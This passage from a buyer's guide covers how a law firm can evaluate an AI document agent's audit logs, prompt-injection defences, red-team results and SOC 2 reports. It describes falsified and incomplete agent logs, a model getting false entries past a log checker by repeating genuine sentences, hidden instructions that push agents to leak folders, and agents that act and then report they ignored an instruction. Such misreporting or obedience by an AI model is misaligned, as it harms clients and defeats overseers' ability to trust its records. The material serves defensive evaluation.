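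A hash chain can expose only the first of these faults. Auditors already treat the other two separately. Zhao and colleagues point to ISA 315, an auditing standard that distinguishes whether recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded.

### Sixteen frameworks, each with one writer

*Hearsay* measures how far agents' logs fall short on all three. It examined 16 agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, which software adds to without rewriting earlier entries, and the other 13 had no such log. In all three cases the framework wrote the log itself, so an outsider would still have to trust the framework.

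For this part of the work, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each framework's source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A DeepSeek model repeated the exercise, also found no such record, and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. No person rechecked the verdicts. The researchers also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, so the law firm has a reason to ask its vendor about logging but can't infer the answer from this result.

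They then added a hash chain to one of the frameworks, the coding agent aider, and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This was inevitable, because aider computed each hash from the already falsified record, but it is a good demonstration for a buyer who has heard that a log is "cryptographically secured".

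SWE-agent, another coding agent, lost records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record looked complete and contained nothing false, but it lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected a call's arguments.

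The rejected calls never ran, so SWE-agent didn't hide anything it had done. But attempts matter too. If a hidden instruction led the document agent to try to email the whole folder to a stranger, and the harness blocked the attempt, the firm would want to know.

### Can a careful reader notice?

To test whether readers notice a false record, the researchers copied 115 records and made one careful change to each copy, either removing, altering or inventing something. Three models and a panel of 20 people then judged the originals and copies without knowing which was which. Three panel members read each record, and the majority decided.

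| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it flagged records indiscriminately. Claude was the best of the four at distinguishing altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half the alterations and did no better on large changes than on small ones. Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones.

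Given the record, the same models correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A firm could sensibly use a model to find out from a log what went wrong, but it shouldn't use one to decide whether the log is genuine.

### What a second record can catch

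The researchers' remedy was a ledger that the harness could not write to. A proxy between the harness and the model recorded every request and reply, and other software recorded every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

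For the strictest test, they fixed the comparison rules before making 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing calls in 15 of the unaltered records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls.

In an earlier round, the program reported 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions chosen beforehand it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms had a single harmless cause, and exemptions written afterwards reduced the false alarms to one. A firm setting up this kind of comparison for a new product will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

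The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to get false entries past them. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only that the ledger contained the sentence. The fix was to let each ledger item support only one entry. Similarly, one delivery at the firm's mail gateway should account for only one email in the vendor's log.

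The ledger works only if the harness can't reach the model except through the proxy and whoever runs the ledger is honest. The model provider can help check the second condition. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's own copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. Recording both sides also matters. When the researchers built a harness that told the model a failed test had passed, the model's side of the ledger showed the same false result. The other side had recorded the test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this revealed the deception in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An exit code shows little beyond that, though, so a subtler change to a run's last output could go undetected.

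The law firm couldn't install such a ledger itself because the document agent runs on the vendor's servers. The experiments also didn't involve email, and in the GPT-5.5 runs the proxy was the only way out of the sandbox. The firm's nearest equivalents are its own mail gateway and file service, which record what the agent did but not what it attempted.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a broader system in which the user's side, the agent and each outside service would write separate records, linked by a shared identifier. The service would record the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported. Their text is an individual proposal to the IETF, not a standard, and they acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of services that refuse to keep records or operators who collude.

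### What each entry should contain

Two published lists of the minimum fields for a log entry differ on whether it should include the action's arguments. One is in IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July 2026 text that became AIMS. The other is in *MCP08:2025* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks.

| Field | IETF draft | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Time, agent and tool | Yes | Yes |
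| User the agent acts for | Yes, when there is one | Yes, if applicable |
| Arguments, such as the recipient | No | Yes |
| Result | No | A summary |
| Whether the system authorised the action | Yes | No |
| Identifier for matching other logs | Yes | For the session only |
| Risk assessment behind the decision | Yes | No |
| Revocations and their causes | Yes | No |

The IETF draft concentrates on whether the agent was allowed to act, and OWASP's list on what it did, but a firm needs a record of both. OWASP's separate guidance on tool misuse, quoted in Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents*, also calls for logs of "all tool invocations and parameter changes".

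For the document agent, each entry should also include the attachment's hash, the approval that covered the email, the agent's version, and the identifier that the mail service gave the message. The message identifier makes it much easier to match the two systems' records, because their clocks can disagree by a few seconds. The sample entry that Zhao and colleagues constructed has all of these except the message identifier.

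### The Copilot gap

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing which file it had read. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files unnoticed. Korman noticed the problem while trying to trigger log entries for a product under development, so other customers could have caused the same gap by accident. Nobody has published a count of affected records.

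Korman describes the audit log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event logged without the file's name. If the second account is right, an administrator who only counted events would not have noticed the problem.

Korman reported the problem on 4 July. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It assigned no CVE, the public reference number for a security flaw, partly because it would update Copilot automatically, so customers didn't need to do anything. By Korman's account, Microsoft told him on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman says Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar request, and the audit record listed the files.

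Relying on an automatic update makes sense for most flaws, but less sense for a flaw in a log. The update corrected only future entries. A law firm that had searched its July log to find out who had read a client's file might have reached the wrong answer, and would have had no reason to search again.

A second record might not have helped either. When Copilot reads a file for a user, Microsoft logs a Copilot event instead of the usual file-access event, a choice Korman considers correct. If the Copilot event lacks the file's name, there may be no storage entry to compare it with. Customers could also retrieve Copilot interactions from users' mailboxes and through an API, but Microsoft's software writes those records too.

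### Vendors that document what they leave out

Some vendors state what their logs omit. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*, the documentation for the security company's MCP server, explains that the log holds only a summary of each response. The log also hides the value of any argument whose name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". Zscaler accepts that this will sometimes hide harmless values. A buyer can work out from this description that the log would hide every recipient if the document agent's mail tool called its recipient field "key_contact".

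Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* warns that when an administrator switches audit logging off, the product still enforces access rules but records nothing. An undated post from Office 365 for IT Pros, *Interpreting Audit Events for Copilot for Microsoft 365*, notes that Copilot's audit events didn't cover its use in Outlook, though this may have changed since. That gap would matter more to a firm mainly worried about email than the events the log did cover.

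### Would fuller logs endanger clients' privacy?

A detailed log of the document agent's work could become a second copy of the client's folder, which other people might read or steal. Partly for this reason, Velida, who built an agent that answers questions about personal health data, logs the names of tools but not their arguments. Logs can also create legal exposure. Office 365 for IT Pros reports the law firm Redgrave's point that if records show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

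Much of this risk comes from logging content, which the firm doesn't need to answer its main questions. To check who received an attachment, an auditor needs only the recipient and the attachment's hash. Kühlewind and Birkholz also recommend putting a hash in the shared record and keeping the content elsewhere under tighter control. Hashing works less well for short values such as email addresses, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Encryption protects a recipient better.

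Redaction can also go too far. AWS recommends removing personal data before a log reaches storage, because anyone who opens the stored log can see that data. But a recipient's address is personal data, and without it nobody can check whether the agent followed a rule about recipients. OWASP lists "overly broad log suppression" as a warning sign and suggests masking or encrypting sensitive fields instead. The vendor could store the addresses in encrypted form while the firm keeps the key.

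The objection is strongest against reasoning traces and complete prompts, which can quote privileged documents at length. A ledger like the one in *Hearsay* has the same problem, because it stores everything that passes between the harness and the model. The firm could reasonably ask its vendor to delete all of these records within days and keep the short activity entries for years. It may still have to accept the risk that Redgrave describes, since any log that identifies the files an agent opened would create that risk.

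### What to disclose about logging

For each log it offers, a vendor should state:

- which events it covers and which it doesn't, including reads, refused or failed calls, scheduled runs and sub-agents
- which system writes it, and who can edit it, delete it or switch it off
- the fields in each entry, and which values the vendor hides or shortens
- how long the vendor keeps it, and whether the buyer can choose
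- the delay before an event appears
- whether the buyer can export all of it at any time, in what format and at what cost
- whether the vendor will tell buyers when it finds that past entries are missing or wrong

The delay matters most during an incident. If entries take a day to appear, a firm that checks the log an hour after a leak could wrongly conclude that the agent sent only one email.

### A reconciliation test

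The firm can check a log by having the agent perform a known set of actions, then comparing what the tester asked for, what the vendor's log contains, and what the firm's own systems recorded.

1. Set up a mailbox and folder that only the agent uses, so that no person's activity gets mixed in.
2. Write a list of actions, each with its own code word in the subject line or file name. Include some that should fail.
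3. Run them in the chat, on a schedule and through a sub-agent, and note the times.
4. Wait for the longest delay the vendor has stated, then export all the logs.
5. Match every delivery to one entry in the vendor's log, then every entry to one delivery. Do the same for file reads.
6. Compare the recipient, attachment hash and other fields in each matched pair.

Suppose the tester asks for 40 emails. The gateway shows 39 deliveries and the vendor's log lists 38 emails as sent, which looks like a single missing entry. But matching them one by one might give this result:

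| Result | Emails | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| In both logs | 37 | The entries are good if the fields also agree |
| Only in the gateway's log | 2 | The vendor's log left out two emails |
| Only in the vendor's log | 1 | The log lists an email as sent that never went out |

Comparing the totals would have hidden two of these three faults. If an action is missing from both logs, the agent may never have attempted it, or may have used a route that neither log covers, so the tester should check the recipient's inbox.

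File reads are harder to reconcile. If the vendor keeps a search index of the folder, the agent can answer from that copy, and the file service will record no read. To check for this, the tester can change a file and immediately ask the agent about it. An answer based on the old text suggests that the agent used a stored copy. As the Copilot case shows, the storage log may also record an agent's reads differently from a person's, or the reads may appear only in the agent's own log.

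Forty clean results would still allow a failure rate of up to about 7.5% by the 3/*n* rule, but the variety of the actions matters more here than their number. Copilot's gap appeared when a user asked it not to include a link, and SWE-agent's gap appeared when the model made several calls at once. Testing with forty ordinary emails would have revealed neither gap. The list should therefore include a summary without a link, a request that needs several tools at once, a blind copy, two identical emails in the same minute, a refused approval and a retry after an error.

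A colleague who hasn't seen the list can then try to reconstruct the day from the vendor's log alone. OWASP recommends regular drills of this kind. If the colleague can't tell which client's summary went to which address, the entries lack a field the firm would need after a real leak.

The firm should repeat the test after major updates and reconcile its real email every month. A vendor could recognise a test account and log it more carefully, but doing the same for a year of ordinary work would be much harder.

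## Prompt injection: kinds of defence and how to read test results

A vendor can make two different promises about prompt injection. The first is that its agent will rarely follow hidden instructions, and the second is that the agent can do only limited harm when it does follow them. Training and filters support the first promise, and the main evidence for it is how often particular attackers succeeded in tests. Limits in the product's design support the second, and a buyer can check many of these limits without knowing how to carry out an attack.

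### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it instead of storing it. Developers largely fixed this by sending their own commands separately from the data, so the database never treats text from the form as a command.

A language model has no separate input for data. It receives the vendor's standing instructions, the lawyer's request and the text of the client's folder as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. Google notes that developers often put special control tokens around the standing instructions. But the model has only learned in training to treat those tokens as important, and nothing forces it to do so.

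Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay quoted by Willison (2025), argue that the obvious repairs fail too. An attacker can imitate the markers or claim a higher priority than the user, and adding a second model gives the attacker another target. Summarising a long conversation doesn't clean it either, because the summary can include the hidden instruction.

Even with perfect labels, the agent would face the harder problem of deciding when to act on a request in a document. Suppose a letter in the folder ends with "please send a copy to my accountant". If the lawyer asked for a summary, the agent should only mention the request. If the lawyer asked the agent to deal with the letter, it should perhaps send the copy. The same sentence is data in one task and an instruction in the other, so the agent has to judge what the lawyer wanted and whether the client really wrote the letter.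 According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Training and filters

Suppose the other side's documents contain a hidden instruction to email the whole folder to a stranger. A product that relies on training and filters might handle it like this:

1. The harness changes the appearance of the documents' text so that the model can more easily tell that it came from outside.
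2. A classifier, a model trained on known attacks, scans the text and flags anything suspicious.
3. The main model reads the text. Its developer has trained it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the vendor's instructions and the user's above anything in a document, so it will probably not obey.
4. If the model proposes the email anyway, another classifier may flag the proposal.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, covers all of these methods. It calls classifiers "probabilistic" controls, which reduce the chance of a successful attack but don't rule it out.

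Multiplying the failure rates of several layers can make them look stronger than they are. If the first classifier misses 10% of attacks, the model obeys 5% of those, and the last classifier misses 20% of the resulting proposals, multiplying gives an attack success rate of 0.1%. That figure is right only if an attack's success against one layer has no bearing on its success against the next. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the product will keep the attacks that get through every layer.

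Filters also interrupt legitimate work. Legal correspondence is full of requests and demands, which a classifier may mistake for injected instructions. If it flags one clean document in 200, about 78% of folders with 300 clean documents will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The vendor can make the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks. A buyer therefore needs both the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate, measured at the same sensitivity setting.

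### CaMeL: planning without reading the documents

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't depend on detecting hidden instructions. It keeps the model that plans the work away from the documents. Applied to the law firm's agent, it would work like this:

1. The lawyer asks for a summary of the folder, emailed to the client. A planning model receives only this request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program reads the files, has them summarised, looks up the client's address in the firm's contacts and sends the summary there.
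2. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the files.
3. The interpreter gives their text to a second model, which has no tools. A hidden instruction may deceive this model, but all it can do is return text.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. The address came from the firm's contacts, and the summary came from documents that outsiders may have written.
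5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that a recipient's address must come from the contacts or from the lawyer.

A hidden instruction could make the second model write a stranger's address into the summary. But the program doesn't take the recipient from the summary, so the email still goes to the client. This answers part of Schneier and Raghavan's objection to separate models. The attacker gains another model to deceive, but deceiving it achieves much less.

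The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, not whether the summary is accurate. An instruction in a document could make the second model leave out a damaging letter, and the client would still receive the misleading summary as planned.

CaMeL also makes an agent less useful. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The hardest tasks for such a design are those where the next step depends on a document's contents. If the lawyer says "do whatever the client's last letter asks", the planning model can't write a complete program without seeing the letter. Michael and Roesner likewise say that this kind of separation struggles to stay flexible while the agent runs. They also point out that CaMeL fixes its policies in the product's architecture, and that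 nobody has yet extended it to let each user set their own.

A vendor that advertises a design like this should disclose who or what writes the policies. In some research systems, a language model generates the enforcement code for each task. Michael and Roesner don't count those systems as deterministic, partly because it is hard to keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the code.

### The rule of two

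Meta's "rule of two", from October 2025, is simpler. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes content that an outsider may have written
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The three properties resemble Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. The trifecta is mainly about stolen data, while Meta's third property also includes harmful changes, such as deleting a file.

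The document agent has all three. The firm could remove one, but each choice has a cost:

| What the firm removes | How the agent would work | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' content | It reads only papers that the firm's own staff wrote | Summaries of anything from the other side |
| Private data | It reads only public court filings | Summaries of the client's folder, which was the purpose of the product |
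| Outside action | It writes the summary for the lawyer to send | Automatic delivery |

For a law firm, the last choice, removing the email tool, is probably the least inconvenient, because the lawyer only has to copy the summary into an email. But it may not be enough, because an agent that can open web pages can also leak data by including private text in the address it requests. Some developers therefore stop their agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, according to Frontier Model Forum.

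The brief also describes partial limits, such as reading email only from trusted senders or sending it only to approved recipients. If the firm's mail gateway allows only the client's address as a recipient, the agent still has all three properties, but it can't email the folder to a stranger. That limit fits the document agent better than a ban on sending. It doesn't help if the person who planted the instruction can read the client's mailbox, as an estranged spouse might in a divorce case.

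Supervision is a weaker substitute. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the most informative prompt.

A rule applied to each session separately can miss an attack that crosses sessions through memory. An agent without an email tool might read a hostile document on Monday and save part of it, including a hidden instruction, to memory. On Tuesday, in a new session, the agent has the email tool and reads the memory. If the vendor treats memory as trusted, neither session breaks the rule, yet the instruction has reached an agent that can act on it. The same can happen when one agent reads the documents and passes notes to another that sends mail. A vendor that claims to follow the rule should say how it treats memory and messages between agents, and whether it checks the rule again when a user connects another service.

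### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A scenario is one combination of a task, a setting and a forbidden action. For example, an agent might be summarising a folder while an attacker tries to make the agent email the folder to a stranger.

Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of 60 scenarios, and nine of the 6,000 attempts succeed, spread across three scenarios. The attack success rate is 0.15% per attempt but 5% per scenario. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its agent "resisted 99.85% of attacks", although a persistent attacker succeeded in one scenario in 20.

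If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The same calculation applies to the second model that misses 1% of forbidden emails.

Real attempts are not independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

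One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are immune, and each attempt in the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 43% of scenarios rather than 63%. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, so 99 further attempts gain the attacker nothing.

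Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. The chance of success then rises as the attempts continue. A buyer therefore can't calculate the success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and the vendor has to measure it.

The firm also has to estimate how many attempts its attackers would get. Opposing counsel might serve three sets of documents in a year and never see how the agent reacts. An agent that reads a public mailbox and replies to strangers gives them as many attempts as they like, with feedback after each one. Scheduled work also adds attempts, because an agent that rereads the same hostile document every night could follow the instructions in it on any of those nights, without further effort by the attacker.

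### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed test uses a prepared set of attacks. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing two versions of a product, but developers can train against it, and a real attacker will adapt rather than use only the prepared attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, including prompting, training and filtering methods. The security claim for design limits like CaMeL's is different, so a high attack success rate against a filter isn't evidence against them.

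Models have improved a lot since then. The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. But repeated attempts still make an attack more likely to succeed, as the agent-swarm study of Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed.

A score of zero can also mean that the attacks were too weak. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long business tasks, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits from finding flaws because it sells security services, while a model's developer benefits from finding none. Still, the result is a reason to ask whether the attacks in a test that found nothing have ever succeeded against a comparable model.

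### Model alone or whole product

The same model can be very safe in one product and easy to deceive in another. VentureBeat collected these figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6:

| Where the model worked | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| A graphical interface, with extended thinking | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
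| A graphical interface, with extended thinking | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| A graphical interface, with extended thinking | 200 | On | 57.1% |

A vendor that quoted only the first row would tell a law firm almost nothing about how the model behaves when it operates a screen. The last two rows show how much the safeguards helped in that setting, but the test may have been small. Counts of 11 and 8 successes out of 14 scenarios would give exactly these percentages. If so, the safeguards' measured benefit is a difference of three scenarios.

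The document agent's vendor probably buys its model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI and writes its own harness. The developer's test results may then be too optimistic if the developer used safeguards that the vendor doesn't, or too pessimistic if the vendor has added limits of its own. Even standing instructions can change the results. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the bare model. That finding concerns requests from users, not prompt injection, but it shows why a vendor can't assume that a score from one setting applies to another.

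A model's name may not identify the safeguards either. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### Reading the 2026 figures

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. An attacker types a direct injection into the chat, but hides an indirect one in content that the agent reads. The failure rate was hundreds of times as high for indirect attacks (2.87%, against 0.01%), and that is the rate that matters for an agent reading the other side's documents. Indirect attacks have worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a flaw cited by Cross, EchoLeak, could let an attacker take data without the user doing anything.

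Anthropic's launch page for its September model, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls it "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The model's *System Card* (2026) is more cautious. It says that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe the model better than they describe Anthropic's products. Buyers won't find these details on the launch page.

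Readers can also easily misjudge a success rate if they don't know whether it counts scenarios or attempts. The agency Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios, almost every scenario withstood all 200 attempts. If it is the share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The second reading seems more likely, because a test would need about 240 scenarios for a single failure to give 0.41%.

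The table puts the figures in one form, as the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Test | Success rate | What the law firm would still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | The attacker's budget, and the tools and permissions the model had |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The result in the vendor's own harness, with email |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | Which tools and harms the scenarios covered |
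| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The same |
| Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% | Whether this counts attempts or scenarios, and the result for office work |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% | The same |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attacker, 150 queries | 13% | The result with the vendor's limits in place |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attacker, largest budget | 34% | Whether a real attacker could afford that budget |

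Only a few of these rows are comparable. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan test, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 at coding, and Gemini 4 Argon did worse as the attacker's budget grew. Because the tests differed, the table is not evidence that GPT-6 Sol, at 2.87%, is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, at 13%. Standard tests would help, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that many problems in agent security still lack them.

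The zero for Opus 5 is good news for people who use Anthropic's browser agent. But if the 129 scenarios were independent, the failure rate in scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the 3/*n* rule. The document agent doesn't work in a browser, so its vendor would have to run its own test.

Results also become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a system card that includes a section on prompt injection in agents. A vendor that has moved its product to Fable 5.2 should cite that card and repeat its own tests on the new version.

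### What a red-team disclosure should contain

A red-team test is one in which people or programs attack a product, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The result is useful to a buyer only if the vendor also discloses:

- the version of the model, harness and connectors, and the dates of the test
- the configuration, including tools, permissions, approval settings and safeguards, and whether customers get the same one by default
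- what the attacker knew, such as the source code or standing instructions, and what feedback the attacker received
- the attacker's budget and the number of attempts in each scenario, and whether the attacker could adapt
- the number of scenarios and how the testers chose them
- what counted as harm, and whether a person, a model or the services' own records decided
- success rates both per attempt and per scenario, with the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed
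- who ran the test, who paid, and whether the testers could publish without the vendor's consent
- how many failures remain unfixed, and what an attacker could achieve with them

The definition of harm can change a test result completely. If a hidden instruction leads the model to propose an email to a stranger, and the mail gateway rejects it, the attack succeeded against the model but failed against the product. A vendor should report the attack success rate for both. The rate for the model shows how much the firm depends on the gateway, and the rate for the product shows what an attacker could have achieved with the gateway in place.

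For the document agent, a complete statement could be quite short:

> We paid an outside company to attack version 3.2, with its default settings, between 2 and 13 November 2026. The testers had our documentation but not our source code, saw every reply, and could adapt their attacks. They made 100 attempts in each of 60 scenarios. We counted a success when the mail gateway delivered an email to anyone except the client. Nine attempts succeeded, in three scenarios. We have fixed two of the three. The third can still expose the summary, but not the original files. In a separate run without attacks, the agent completed 188 of 200 ordinary tasks.

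In response to this statement, the firm could turn off automatic sending until the vendor fixed the third scenario, or restrict recipients at its own gateway. The vendor can describe the remaining harm without publishing instructions for causing it.

A shared vocabulary would make such statements easier to compare. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, focused on agents. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A separate index lists attacks on agents so that other documents can refer to individual entries. If a vendor listed the entries it tested, buyers could see which ones it left out. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the entries may change. The taxonomy doesn't set a passing score, so a vendor can't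 claim that its agent has passed it.

### A test with harmless planted instructions

The firm can run a basic test itself in an account that contains only invented documents. The test needs a forbidden action that is harmless and leaves a visible trace, such as emailing a code word to an outside address the firm owns.

1. Give the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a folder, and check that it can do it.
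2. Ask for the forbidden action directly, as the user. This shows whether the agent is able to do it at all.
3. Put a plainly worded request for the same action in one of the documents, and give the agent the ordinary task again in a new session.
4. Repeat this with other kinds of content that the agent normally reads, such as incoming email, and in scheduled runs.
5. Remove the planted text from the folder, start another session and give the agent a new task, to see whether its memory still contains the request.
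6. Run the same tasks with clean documents, so that ordinary mistakes don't look like successful attacks.

The second step prevents a common misreading. If the agent refuses to email the address even when the user asks, a refusal in the third step doesn't show whether it can recognise a planted instruction. But if code causes the refusal, that is a more valuable finding, because the same code will stop a deceived agent. The firm can check this by calling the connector directly, as in the scope tests.

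The tester should judge each run by the records kept by the mail and file services. An agent may send the email and then report that it ignored the suspicious instruction, or it may quote the instruction in its summary without having obeyed it.

| What happened | What the firm learns |
|---|---|
| The email arrived | Nothing in the product stopped this instruction |
| The agent proposed the email, and the product or gateway blocked it | The instruction deceived the model, but a limit worked |
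| The agent never proposed the email | The model or a filter resisted this wording |
| No email was sent, but the summary changed | The instruction influenced the agent's work without causing a forbidden action |

To distinguish the second result from the third, the firm needs a log that includes blocked attempts. The last result is easy to overlook. To check for it, a tester can plant a request in the folder to leave one invented fact out of the summary, then compare that summary with one made from a copy of the folder without that request.

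The firm should also measure how much the defence interferes with normal work. It can include harmless requests that belong in the documents, such as a request for a meeting in a client's letter, and count how often the agent stops or omits them. If the vendor offers a stricter mode, the firm can run the same 50 ordinary tasks with and without it and compare how many the agent completes.

Plain requests like these are much weaker than a skilled attacker's. If one succeeds, the firm has good reason not to connect the product to real folders until the vendor fixes the problem. If they all fail, the firm should still ask for the results of an adaptive test, and should keep the recipient limit at its gateway whatever the results.

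## SOC 2 reports and other certificates: what the auditor examined

The law firm can test many of its document agent's limits from outside, but not whether the vendor's engineers can read the access tokens the vendor stores. For that it has to rely on someone who has looked inside the company, and the usual evidence is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules, and only licensed accounting firms can sign the reports.

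### How an examination works

1. The vendor's management describes its system, meaning the software, people, procedures and data behind the service.
2. Management decides which of five categories the examination will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Tevora, a firm that assesses companies' security, explains that security is the foundation and that a vendor can include the others depending on its services and its customers' needs.
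3. Management chooses its controls, the procedures it will use to meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria for those categories. The criteria are general. One of them is about restricting access to authorised people, and the vendor decides how to do that.
4. The accounting firm tests the controls. It interviews staff, inspects records, watches people work and sometimes repeats a procedure itself.
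5. The accounting firm gives its opinion. It also reports exceptions, the cases in which a control didn't work as described.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the vendor requires a manager to approve anyone who gets access to the token store. For Type 1, the auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense. For Type 2, the auditor might also pick 25 access requests from the past year and look for an approval on each.

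The choice of categories matters for agents. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* (2026), the download page for a report on its Agentforce Operations product, lists security, availability and confidentiality. It omits processing integrity, which covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. Of the five categories, this one comes closest to covering whether the agent did what the user wanted. The page also gives a reporting period that ended on 30 June 2026 and an update date of 9 June. An auditor can't finish testing a period three weeks before it ends, so a buyer should check the dates in the report itself.

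People call a report "clean" when the auditor's opinion is unqualified, which means the controls met the criteria in all material respects. A clean report can still list exceptions and rest on small samples. If all 25 sampled access requests had approvals, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. With one exception in the 25, it could be as high as about 18%.

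### What lies outside the boundary

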